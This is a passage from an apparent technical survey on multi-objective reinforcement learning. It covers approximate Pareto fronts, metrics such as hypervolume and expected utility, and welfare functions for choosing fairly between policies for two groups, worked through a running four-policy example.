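If neighbouring points are nearly the same, one of them will do. An $\varepsilon$-approximate front makes this precise. It is a set of achievable value vectors such that, for every achievable $\mathbf{V}$, some $\mathbf{V}'$ in the set satisfies

$$V_i \leq (1+\varepsilon)\,V'_i \quad \text{for every objective } i$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no policy can beat the set's best match by more than 10% on any objective. For the programme's four deterministic policies, the smallest sets are:

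| Largest factor by which any policy is better | Smallest set |
|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | A, B, C, D |
| 1.33 | A, B, D |
| 1.43 | B, D |
| 2 | B |

B alone is enough for a tolerance of a factor of 2, because it gives group 1 a total of 7 out of a possible 10 and group 2 a total of 3 out of a possible 6. Group 2 may not accept 3 as close enough to 6. The choice of tolerance determines whether D, the best policy for group 2, appears on the list.

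The zero point also matters, because the definition uses ratios and needs positive values. Adding 100 to every total doesn't affect the choice between policies, but it turns A into (110, 101) and D into (101, 106). Every policy is then within 10% of all the others on both objectives.

#### The grid

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000) that a small approximate front exists for practically any problem with a fixed number of objectives. They divide the range of each objective into intervals whose upper end is $1+\varepsilon$ times the lower end, which cuts objective space into a grid of cells. Two points in the same cell differ by at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ on every objective, so one point per cell is enough.

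With two objectives, the cells form columns, and it is enough to keep the point in each column that does best on the second objective. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the intervals for the programme are 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16. Group 1's total puts A in the last interval, B and C in the third, and D in the first. C is better than B for group 2, so A, C and D remain.

The set is small because the intervals get wider as the values increase. Suppose each objective can range from 1 to 15,000 and the tolerance is 10%. Since 1.1^101 is about 15,159, 101 intervals cover the range. The bound for two objectives is then 101 policies, even if the exact front has billions of points. Squaring the top of the range to 225 million would only double the number of intervals. In Etessami and colleagues' example, where all values lie within a factor of 2, eight intervals are enough.

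#### Finding the points

A small set exists, but it may be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that it can be found efficiently exactly when a simpler problem can be solved efficiently. The simpler problem is to take a minimum for each objective and either produce a solution that meets all of them or establish that no solution exceeds them all by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. An algorithm can solve this problem at every corner of the grid and keep the solutions it finds.

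For decision processes with randomised policies, a linear programme can determine whether some policy meets a required minimum on every objective. This works because the minimums and the balance equations that describe how a policy can spend its time are all linear, and fast algorithms exist for solving linear programmes. Etessami and colleagues used this to prove that one can compute an $\varepsilon$-approximate front in time polynomial in the size of the process and in $1/\varepsilon$, for a fixed number of objectives. They credit Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger with the earlier result for discounted rewards.

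A board can also answer such questions without computing a front. If it requires averages of at least 5 for group 1 and 4 for group 2, a linear programme returns a mix of B and D. If it requires at least 6 and 4, the programme has no solution, which means that the two targets cannot be met together.

When solutions must be deterministic, a small approximate front still exists but may be hard to find. In examples from Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, an efficient method exists for finding shortest routes with several costs, but none exists for cutting a network in two with two kinds of cost unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

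#### How close to the smallest set?

The grid can keep more points than necessary. For a factor of 2, it kept three of the programme's policies, although B alone would have been enough. Better methods exist for two objectives. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020), an efficient algorithm can get within twice the smallest possible size whenever the question about minimums is easy, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP.

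*One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) reports that, with three or more objectives, no general method based on that question can stay within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. Loosening the tolerance slightly avoids this limit. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) gives a bound for that case that grows only with the logarithm of the smallest size.

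The tolerance can differ between objectives, and some approximate sets allow a shortfall on all but one chosen objective. If the board accepts a shortfall of up to a factor of 2 for group 1 but no loss for group 2, it needs three policies, such as B, C and D, instead of B alone.

### The number of objectives

Every bound so far grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 101 intervals per objective, the grid needs up to 101 policies for two objectives, 10,201 for three and 1,030,301 for four. Hayes and colleagues mention a study of tank purchases that considered seventeen objectives. For that many objectives, the same grid gives a bound of about $10^{32}$ policies, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, although the true front might be far smaller.

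Weighted sums do not avoid the problem. For convex problems, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis describe a simple algorithm that tries every combination of whole-number weights from 0 to $4k^2/\varepsilon$ on $k$ objectives. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 10%, there are about 26,000 combinations for two objectives and 170 billion for four. Many are redundant, and together they are only guaranteed to cover policies whose own values on the different objectives are within a factor of 2 of each other.

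Extra objectives also enlarge the front, because they give policies new ways to avoid being dominated. The fifth policy, worth (6, 3), was off the programme's front because B dominated it. If the board adds cost as a third objective and the fifth policy is the cheapest, it joins the front because no other policy dominates it.

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) uses a front to find the best policy for someone who overweights unlikely outcomes, as prospect theory says people do. This is not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The method first approximates the front in polynomial time, then searches it for the best point. The running time depends less on the size of the decision process than on the number of possible outcomes, the largest utility and the precision. It is unlikely to be polynomial in the number of outcomes, but the method remains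 practical because that number is usually small.

### What a point costs, and who has to look at it

The number of points on a front is a poor guide to how long it takes to compute, because the time per point varies enormously. A front of 34,243 vectors takes under ten hours at one second per vector, while a front of 100 neural-network policies takes 100 days if each trains for a day and the runs go one after another. Kim and colleagues note that finding the best policy for even one measure of welfare can take a lot of computation, but also that the choice may be limited to a few already trained policies. In that case, a computer can simulate each one and compare the results.

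Researchers have reduced this computation in ways that the size bounds do not reflect. The edge-walking search by Li and colleagues needs only one full solve, whereas Optimistic Linear Support needs at least one for each corner. A preference-conditioned network uses a single training run for all trade-offs.

Computing even a single point on the front can be intractable, whatever the front's size. The favourable results for randomising assume that the objectives differ only in their rewards. If the objectives are instead scenarios with different transition probabilities, such as a wet year and a dry year for the reservoir, the set of achievable values is still convex. But Grand-Clément notes that even maximising the plain average over two scenarios is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

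How much computing time is too much also depends on the stakes. A week that would be long for a benchmark is very little for a decision about a dam. Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* that for decisions that rarely change, the time spent finding a good policy is often negligible compared with the policy's effects.

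The same researchers judge each policy by its worst, average and best case. They find that most non-trivial problems have far too many undominated policies to compute them all, partly because they compare policies separately from every starting state, so a process with 100 states effectively has 300 objectives. They say an evenly spread subset is enough in practice, because many of the policies behave alike.

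For the people who have to choose a policy, a plot of 36 points in two dimensions is easy to read, and so are the programme's two line segments, although they contain infinitely many points. But a table of 36 policies with nine objectives each has 324 numbers, and no plot shows them all clearly, however fast the computer is.

Whether the front is too large therefore depends on what has to be computed. If the task is to list every undominated deterministic policy, the front is too large in the worst case, and the treasure counts show that this case is plausible once chance is involved. If policies can be randomised, the worst case is still bad, but the proof relies on a contrived problem, and nobody has shown that typical problems have too many corners. If an approximation is enough, the front is not too large for two or three objectives when the model is known and small enough for linear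 programming. The claim that it is too large becomes credible again as the number of objectives grows.

That last version fits the problem Kim and colleagues study better than the general claim they cite, because they treat each stakeholder as an objective. In their health programme the stakeholders are brackets of age and education, and each added bracket can multiply the size of the grid. They instead propose a small set of policies, whose size does not grow exponentially with the number of people it serves.

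## How an approximate front is scored

Sets of policies are hard to compare because dominance can't always rank them. If one algorithm returns A and D for the programme and another returns B and C, no policy in either set dominates one in the other. Researchers therefore reduce each set to a number. Any number that ranks sets like these relies on an assumption about what people want, so the choice of number matters.

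### Hypervolume

The most common score is hypervolume. Choose a reference point $\mathbf{r}$ that is worse than every policy, draw a box from $\mathbf{r}$ to each value vector, and measure the volume that the boxes cover together:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S;\mathbf{r}) = \mathrm{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\pi\in S}\,[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{V}^{\pi}]\Big)$$

With two objectives, this is an area. From the reference point (0, 0), the programme's boxes cover four strips:

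| Group 1's total | Tallest box | Area of strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | D, height 6 | 6 |
| 1 to 4 | C, height 4 | 12 |
| 4 to 7 | B, height 3 | 9 |
| 7 to 10 | A, height 1 | 3 |

The total is 30. Dropping a policy lowers its strip to the height of the next box, or to zero for A. This reduces the total by 3 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. The reduction is largest for B because it sticks out furthest between its neighbours.

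Hypervolume never contradicts dominance. If, for every policy in set B, set A has one that is at least as good on every objective, but not vice versa, then A has the larger hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) that this holds provided the reference point is low enough for every policy to count. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents from people's preferences, describes hypervolume as the only commonly used score with this property. Hypervolume can also be calculated without knowing the true front.

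### The choice of reference point

Some researchers set the reference point to the worst values seen in training, as Hayes and colleagues did for the reservoir. Suppose an early, failed policy gave group 1 a total of −10, so the reference point becomes (−10, 0). D's strip now runs from −10 to 1, and dropping D lowers the score by 22. This is more than dropping any other policy would, even though the board's preferences have not changed.

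| Reference point | Total | Loss without A | Without B | Without C | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 30 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| (−10, 0) | 90 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| (0, −10) | 130 | 33 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 15 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The losses for B and C don't depend on the reference point because each has a neighbour on both sides. Only the losses for the policies at the ends of the front depend on it, and here those are the policies that each group likes best.

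Moving the reference point can also reverse a comparison between sets. With the reference point at (0, 0), B and C score 25, and A and D score 15. With it at (−10, 0), B and C score 65, and A and D score 75. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives a similar example and reports that researchers have not agreed on how to set the point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows a common rule, which sets each coordinate below the front's worst value for that objective by a tenth of the objective's range. For the programme, this rule gives (0.1, 0.5).

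The choice of reference point affects which policies an algorithm keeps when it selects them by hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) reports that the reference point determines which parts of the front a hypervolume-maximising set covers. If the board could keep only two policies, B and C would give the highest hypervolume with a reference point of (0, 0), but B and D would with a reference point of (−10, 0). ParetoPO, by Li and colleagues, scales a language model's rewards by recent gains in hypervolume, so the reference point can influence what the model learns.

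Guerreiro and colleagues write that rescaling an objective does not change how hypervolume ranks sets, while Teoh and colleagues warn of a bias towards objectives with large values. Both claims can be true. Multiplying group 1's rewards and its coordinate of the reference point by 100 multiplies every hypervolume by 100, so the ranking within one problem stays the same. But if researchers average hypervolumes over several problems, the problem with the largest values dominates the average.

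Teoh and colleagues therefore rescale each objective so that its worst value on the best known front becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. They then divide the agent's hypervolume by that of the front. This makes averages across environments fairer, but for the programme it amounts to using (1, 1) as the reference point. An agent that found only B and C would score a perfect 1, despite missing the best policy for each group.

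### Gaps between policies

Other scores measure how evenly the policies cover the front. Xu and colleagues proposed sparsity, which is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring values when the values on each objective are sorted, divided by the number of policies minus one. Lower is better. For the programme, the gaps are 3, 3 and 3 for group 1 and 2, 1 and 2 for group 2, so sparsity is (27 + 9)/3 = 12.

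Sparsity requires no reference point and no true front, but it favours closely spaced policies even if they cover only a small range. B and C alone have a sparsity of 10, which is better than the sparsity of all four policies together. *LEMUR* warns that a front collapsed to a single solution also gets a low, apparently favourable value, and therefore reports sparsity alongside hypervolume.

Madabushi and colleagues instead report spacing, the standard deviation of each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour. The programme's spacing is about 0.22. Any set of two policies gets a perfect 0, wherever the two policies lie.

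### Distance to a reference front

If researchers know the true front, they can measure how close an algorithm came to it. Generational distance is the average distance from each policy found to the nearest point on the front. B alone scores a perfect 0, because points the algorithm missed don't affect the score. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on the front to the nearest policy found, so B alone scores 3.37.

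Distance-based scores such as generational distance, where lower is better, can contradict dominance. In an example from the software engineering review, both objectives are minimized and the reference front is (1, 0) and (0, 10). The point (2, 5) beats (3, 9) on both objectives, but its generational distance is 5.1, against 3.2 for (3, 9). Calculating the distance from only the objectives on which a point is worse than the front removes the contradiction.

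The additive ε-indicator measures the worst shortfall. It is the smallest tolerance, expressed as a difference instead of a ratio, at which the set counts as an $\varepsilon$-approximate front. It is 3 without A, 2 without B or D, and 1 without C. Hayes and colleagues prefer it to hypervolume because it limits how much utility a user can lose. With weights that add up to 1, for instance, the loss can't exceed $\varepsilon$. However, the indicator depends only on the largest gap, so improvements elsewhere don't change it.

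The coverage score that Yang and colleagues used on their fruit tree combines the share of found policies that belong to the true coverage set with the share of that set that the algorithm found. For weighted sums, the programme's coverage set is A, B and D. Finding only A and D scores 0.8, the same as finding only A and B. But users with random weights lose almost nothing on average if B is missing, while those who favour group 2 lose a lot if D is missing.

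#### The missing yardstick

The true front is usually known only for small test problems. Hayes and colleagues list it as known for Deep Sea Treasure and other simple benchmarks, and unknown for all the simulated robots in their table. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources, finds the best possible hypervolume by trying every allocation, but only for its simpler problems.

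Researchers often pool the non-dominated results of all the algorithms they tested and treat those as the front. An algorithm's score then depends on which other algorithms were tested. The software engineering review compares a set of three evenly spaced points with a set of two points between them. When the front is pooled from these two sets, their inverted generational distances are 1.41 and 2.12, so the three-point set scores better. Adding the results of a third algorithm, which lie close to the two points, changes the distances to 1.82 and 1.72, so the two-point set scores better.

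A pooled front may also fall well short of the best achievable one. On HalfCheetah, for instance, Shi and colleagues' simple baseline far outscored PGMORL, so scoring against a front pooled from earlier methods could have made weak results look almost perfect.

Even a perfect metric gives a misleading score if the value vectors are wrong. Hayes and colleagues point out that the values an algorithm learns are estimates, and recommend running each policy separately to measure its values before anyone chooses one. Otherwise, an overestimate can make a front look better than it is.

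### Expected and worst-case utility

Utility-based scores measure what users would get if they could choose from the set. Expected utility averages this over a distribution of utility functions, and maximal utility loss finds the user who loses most compared with the best available set $S^*$:

$$\mathrm{EUM}(S) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\pi\in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{MUL}(S) = \max_u\Big(\max_{\pi\in S^*} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - \max_{\pi\in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big)$$

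Expected utility requires a distribution over users. Maximal utility loss requires a range of possible users rather than a distribution, but it also requires the true front or a good substitute.

If all weights on the two groups are equally likely, the programme's expected utility is 6.4. Dropping one policy has the following effects:

| Policy dropped | Hypervolume lost from (0, 0) | Expected utility lost | Largest utility lost | Weights losing over 10% |
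|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 49% |
| B | 6 | 0.007 | 0.21 | 0% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 0.375 | 2 | 28% |

B contributes the most to hypervolume but almost nothing to expected utility, because few weights favour it and A or D is almost as good under those weights. C contributes nothing to expected utility because of the utility functions chosen. A board that judges policies by how the worse-off group fares would do worse without C.

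The last column follows *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026), which measures the share of weights for which an agent achieves less than 90% of a baseline's utility. The paper uses this share to study a training shortcut that relabels stored experience with the trade-off the agent achieved. The share tracked the resulting damage more closely than a count of distinct trade-offs did, with correlations of −0.73 and 0.40 respectively. It shows how many kinds of user are poorly served, which an average can hide, but it depends on the baseline.

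For a single network that takes weights as input, it also matters whether users get the policy they asked for. Suppose a network has learned policies A and D but gives each to the users who want the other. Its hypervolume is the same as if it had matched them correctly. Its expected utility is also unchanged, at 6.39, if users can choose from the set themselves, but it falls to 2.61 if they must accept the policy the network returns for their weights. *GraphAllocBench* raises this problem with hypervolume, and Bonin and colleagues avoid it by scoring the policy that each request produces.

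### The cost of computing hypervolume

Hypervolume takes longer to compute as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, each strip in the programme is a rectangle. With three, each slice is itself a two-dimensional hypervolume problem, and every further objective adds another level of slicing. For $n$ policies and $d$ objectives, simple slicing takes time proportional to $n^{d-1}$ in the worst case. With 100 policies, $n^{d-1}$ is 100 for two objectives and $10^{16}$ for nine.

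For $n$ policies and $d$ objectives, the fastest algorithm that Guerreiro and colleagues list for four or more objectives takes time proportional to roughly $n^{d/3}$, which is about a million for 100 policies and nine objectives, but they found no available implementation. *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008) notes that the exact problem is #P-hard in the number of objectives, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No algorithm can therefore remain efficient as the number of objectives grows unless P = NP.

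The usual solution is random sampling. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to move in different styles, rescales every objective to run from 0 to 1, draws 200,000 random points and counts how many lie below at least one policy. The error in this fraction is only about 0.001, but the fraction can be tiny when there are many objectives. A policy that reaches half the maximum on each of nine objectives covers only 1/512 of the space, so about 390 of the samples would fall below it and the error would be around 5% of the score. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) describes another sampling method, which needs twice as many samples for each added objective to keep the same error bound.

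Expected utility is cheaper, since it only requires scoring each policy under each sampled weighting. Teoh and colleagues used 100 weightings.

### What recent papers report

Hypervolume remains the standard score, and papers usually report it with one or two others. *C-MORL* (2024) and *BEAVER* (2025), a benchmark with varied environments, both use hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *LEMUR* pair hypervolume with sparsity, while Bonin and colleagues and *One Policy, Many Styles* pair it with expected utility. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) calls hypervolume its "primary figure of merit" and reports expected utility "for completeness".

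None of these scores measures whether a set of policies is useful to a person. Even expected utility is usually calculated with random weights that represent imaginary users. But usefulness can be measured. The software engineering review lists studies of software refactoring (restructuring existing code) in which people rated how useful the proposed solutions were.

### The utility-based critique and a reply

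Hayes and colleagues argue that hypervolume does not correspond to any real notion of value. A new policy at the end of the front can raise it a lot even if no user wants that policy, while a valuable policy close to existing ones may barely change it. Even when users' utility functions are known to be weighted sums of the objectives, hypervolume also rises with policies such as C that none of those users would choose. In the reservoir problem, one training step nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. This is weaker evidence than the general argument, because both percentages depend on where each scale's zero is set, and random weights again stood in for users.

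Teoh and colleagues reply that benchmark tasks often have no meaningful utility function to specify in advance, so they rely mainly on hypervolume. *PRISM* (2026) uses hypervolume because it can be calculated without knowing the true front, but also reports expected utility, conceding that hypervolume has no direct link to value. The two measures can give very different results. In Teoh and colleagues' Super Mario tests, the PCN algorithm reached 4% of the reference front's hypervolume after rescaling, but 40% of its expected utility.

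The reply is reasonable, but hypervolume still makes assumptions about users. Suppose each user names a minimum for each group and is satisfied if some policy meets both. If the minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 10 for group 1 and from 0 to 6 for group 2, the programme's policies satisfy 30 out of every 60 users. Hypervolume is therefore the share of satisfied users multiplied by the area of the possible minimums, here 60. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves a related result about random scoring rules. Each rule scores a policy only on the objective where it does worst relative to a random target. The best score in the set, averaged over these rules, equals hypervolume up to a constant.

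This explains what happened to D. Moving the reference point to (−10, 0) makes group 1's minimums range from −10 to 10, so 55% of the imaginary users set a minimum of 1 or less for group 1, and D suits them well. The board's preferences are the same, but the score is now based on a different population of users.

Hypervolume is a sensible way to compare algorithms when the users are unknown and their preferences may not be weighted sums, because it gives credit to policies like C and respects dominance. If the users' minimum acceptable values are known, the reference point can include them. For example, if the board will not accept less than 2 for group 2, a reference point of (0, 2) gives A no credit, and this time the change reflects a preference the board actually holds.

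## Why the front does not express a notion of welfare

To choose fairly between the programme's policies, the board needs a way to score both groups' rewards together, such as a welfare function. Like a utility function, a welfare function turns a value vector into one number, but the vector's entries are rewards for different people or groups instead of rewards for one user's different goals.

Kim and colleagues, who find the front hard to interpret, work with a family of welfare functions called generalised means, or p-means. For $N$ stakeholders with positive rewards $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the formula is

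$$W_p(\mathbf{x}) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalized mean of the rewards gives more weight to the worse-off as $p$ falls. At $p = 1$ it is the average, or utilitarian welfare, which ranks policies by total reward. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks policies by the product of the rewards. As $p$ approaches minus infinity, it becomes the smallest reward, or egalitarian welfare.

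| Policy | Average ($p=1$) | $p=0.5$ | Geometric mean ($p=0$) | $p=-2$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | **5.5** | 4.33 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1 |
| B (7, 3) | 5 | **4.79** | **4.58** | 3.90 | 3 |
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | **4** |
| D (1, 6) | 3.5 | 2.97 | 2.45 | 1.39 | 1 |

Maximizing the average selects A, maximizing the product selects B, and maximizing the minimum selects C. As $p$ decreases, the choice switches from A to B near $p = 0.73$ and from B to C near $p = -1.63$.

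D is on the front, but no value of $p$ selects it. A gives one group a reward of 10 and the other 1, while D gives one group 6 and the other 1. Any welfare function that treats the groups identically and increases with each group's reward therefore ranks A above D.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, judge policies with a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher John Rawls. You imagine that you will be one of the people affected, but you don't know which one. If the groups are equally large, A gives you an even chance of 10 or 1 and D gives you an even chance of 6 or 1, so nobody behind the veil would choose D. Someone indifferent to risk would choose A, a more cautious person B, and an extremely cautious person C.

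Group sizes affect which option is best. Suppose each number is an average per person and group 2 has three times as many people as group 1. The average over everyone is then 3.25 under A and 4.75 under D, which is the highest of the four. Weighting the two groups equally would give each person in group 2 a third of the weight of each person in group 1. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) defines a weighted version of the family that can account for group sizes.

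### The axioms behind the family

Kim and colleagues justify p-means partly by axioms that no other welfare functions satisfy. Heidari and colleagues set out the derivation, which uses four conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** If everyone is better off, welfare is higher.
- **Symmetry.** Swapping people's names changes nothing.
- **Independence of unconcerned people.** Anyone whose reward is the same under two policies has no effect on how the policies rank.
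- **Independence of common scale.** Multiplying everyone's reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

If welfare also varies continuously with the rewards, the first three conditions imply that one can rank policies by a sum $\sum_i w(x_i)$, with the same function $w$ for everyone. The fourth condition restricts $w$ to powers and logarithms, by a theorem of Debreu and Gorman. The resulting sums rank policies exactly as the p-means do, with the minimum as a limiting case. Determining the welfare values as well as the ranking requires two more axioms, which *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* credits to Cousins.

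Kim and colleagues name monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale, but rules other than the p-means also satisfy all three. One such rule counts the worst-off person's reward three times and everyone else's once. It fails the condition about unconcerned people, which says that someone who gets the same reward under both options should not affect how they rank. Suppose A gives two people rewards of 1 and 10, B gives them 3 and 7, and a third person gets 0 under both. A scores 11 and B scores 10. If the third person instead gets 20 under both, A scores 33 and B scores 36, so the ranking reverses.

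This is not obviously a fault, since a board might reasonably care less about the gap between the two groups if a third group is far worse off than either. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows that a weaker version of the condition also allows rules that weight people by their rank, known as generalised Gini functions. With only two groups, the condition adds nothing to monotonicity, so the derivation needs at least three groups.

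The four conditions also allow values of $p$ above 1, which favour inequality. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules these out by requiring that welfare rise when reward moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one and the gap between them shrinks. Moving one unit in B turns (7, 3) into (6, 4), which raises the product from 21 to 24 but leaves the sum at 10, so the sum fails the principle. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) states that the principle holds for all $p$ below 1, so it does not help choose among those values.

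### What belonging to the front shows

A welfare function is strictly increasing if it rises whenever one reward rises and no other falls. The best policy for such a function must be on the front, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. Every p-mean with a finite $p$ is strictly increasing as long as all rewards are positive. The minimum is not, so it can give a policy the same score as one that dominates it. For example, it would score C the same as a policy worth (5, 4). The usual remedy is to break ties by the next-lowest reward.

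A policy's place on the front shows only that no available policy dominates it. Some increasing function would choose it, but perhaps not one that anybody would defend. A fifth policy worth (10.1, 0) would also be on the front, even though, compared with A, it would take everything from group 2 to give group 1 an extra 1%. Amartya Sen pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an economy can be Pareto optimal while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve, as long as nobody can help the starving without taking something from the rich.

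Dominance also fails to settle some comparisons that look easy. Heidari and colleagues describe one system that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each and another that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The second raises the average from 0.8 to 1.0 and benefits four of the five, but it does not dominate the first, because one person loses 0.02. They write that dominance "does not have much bite" in practice. With more stakeholders, it is more likely that at least one loses.

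### Can weights serve as labels?

A defender of the front might reply that weights can supply the missing value judgements. Most points on a front are best for some weighted sum of the objectives, so one could label each policy with the weights that make it best. B is best when group 1's weight is between 1/3 and 2/5, so it looks like the choice of a board that leans towards group 2.

C would have no label because no weights select it, but units are a bigger problem. If the programme recorded group 1's reward in units twice as large, the recorded values would halve.

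| Policy | New values | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | (3.5, 3) | **6.5** | **10.5** | **3** |
| C | (2, 4) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| D | (0.5, 6) | **6.5** | 3 | 0.5 |

Nobody's situation has changed, and all four policies are still on the front. But B is now best when group 1's weight is between 1/2 and 4/7, so the same policy looks like the choice of a board that leans towards group 1. The sum was highest for A, and now B and D tie. The minimum is now highest for B instead of C, and so is every other p-mean with $p$ below 1. Of the three, only the product is highest for the same policy as before, because halving one group's numbers halves every policy's product.

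Fan and colleagues see a practical advantage in this because engineers who use Nash welfare don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. They contrast it with a hypothetical delivery company whose learning agent neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the weights on those locations, the agent starts to neglect others. The programme behaves in the same way. In the original units, lowering group 1's weight from 0.41 to 0.33 replaces A with D and takes group 1 from 10 to 1.

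### Comparing rewards between people

The change of units matters because the sum and the minimum both compare one group's reward with the other's. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out which comparisons different rules require. For the programme they are:

| Criterion | What must be comparable between the groups | Change of numbers that does not affect the choice |
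|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains and losses | Adding a constant to one group's rewards |
| Minimum | Levels: who is worse off | The same increasing transformation of both groups' rewards |
| Product | Only the zero point | Rescaling one group's rewards |
| Front | Nothing | Any increasing transformation of one group's rewards |

The last row applies to deterministic policies with certain outcomes. If averages over chance matter, only changes of unit and zero point are harmless.

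The product depends on where zero is set. If each group had already collected 20 before the programme began and the board decided to include it, A would become (30, 21), with a product of 630, and B would become (27, 23), with a product of 621. A board using the product would switch from B to A, while the sum and the minimum would choose as before.

Any other finite $p$ needs both a common unit and a common zero. Ratios of welfare between people are meaningful on such a scale, which Nebel (2024) calls the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. Roberts finds it easier to imagine someone who cannot make sense of "three times as well off" than someone who cannot compare gains and losses. The switch at $p = 0.73$ is therefore only as meaningful as the claim that 10 for group 1 is ten times as good as 1 for group 2.

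Weaker comparisons allow fewer welfare functions. Suppose that levels and differences are comparable but there is no meaningful zero, and that the board regards (8, 14) as exactly as good as (10, 10). Roberts shows that the board must then also regard (9, 12) and (6, 18) as exactly as good as (10, 10), so its dislike of inequality cannot grow as the inequality grows.

If welfare cannot be compared between people, a cautious utilitarian can rank one policy above another only when its total welfare would be higher at every exchange rate between the groups. This ranking is the same as Pareto dominance, so the front is the set of policies that such a utilitarian cannot rank below any other.

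Complete ignorance is rare, though. In an example of Sen's that Roberts quotes, most people would accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Even a rough judgement like this can shorten the list. If the board is sure that a unit for group 1 is worth more than half and less than twice as much as a unit for group 2, B has a higher total than C and D at every rate in that range, so only A and B remain.

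### What Harsanyi's theorem supplies

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of adding up utilities. As d'Aspremont and Gevers present it, the main assumptions are that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. It follows from these assumptions that society ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

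The theorem does not determine the weights, and its assumptions allow some of them to be zero or negative. Making them all positive requires the further assumptions that society prefers an option if someone gains and nobody loses, and that only people's utilities matter. Equal weights also require symmetry between people.

A person's attitude to risk determines their utility only up to a choice of unit and zero. Doubling someone's utility numbers and halving their weight gives the same ranking, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses the units. One convention, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utility to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. If the programme's rewards were utilities, this would give A and D a total of 1, B about 1.07 and C about 0.93, so B would rank first. But each person's scale then depends on which extreme options are on the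 list.

Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities, but the programme's numbers are rewards. If both groups dislike risk and their utilities are the square roots of their rewards, weighting those utilities equally gives the same ranking as $p = 0.5$. A utilitarian who accepts all of Harsanyi's argument could then choose B over A.

### Fair on average or fair every time

Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967 with an example about a coin. In the version that d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss, each of two identical twins may receive one unit of utility. The last two columns below show egalitarian welfare applied to the average outcome (SER) and to each outcome separately (ESR).

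| Option | Heads | Tails | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first twin always gets a unit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The coin decides which twin gets a unit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| The coin decides whether both or neither do | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so a symmetric version of Harsanyi's theorem implies that society is indifferent between the three options. But many people prefer the third option to the second because the twins always end up equal, and the second to the first because both twins have a chance. Neither SER nor ESR alone gives this order. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest averaging the two, which gives scores of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 here.

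The second and third options both average (0.5, 0.5), so they are the same point on a front of value vectors. The front can also exclude the policy that a board should choose. C is better for the worse-off group in every run, but it is left off the front because the coin toss between B and D dominates it on average.

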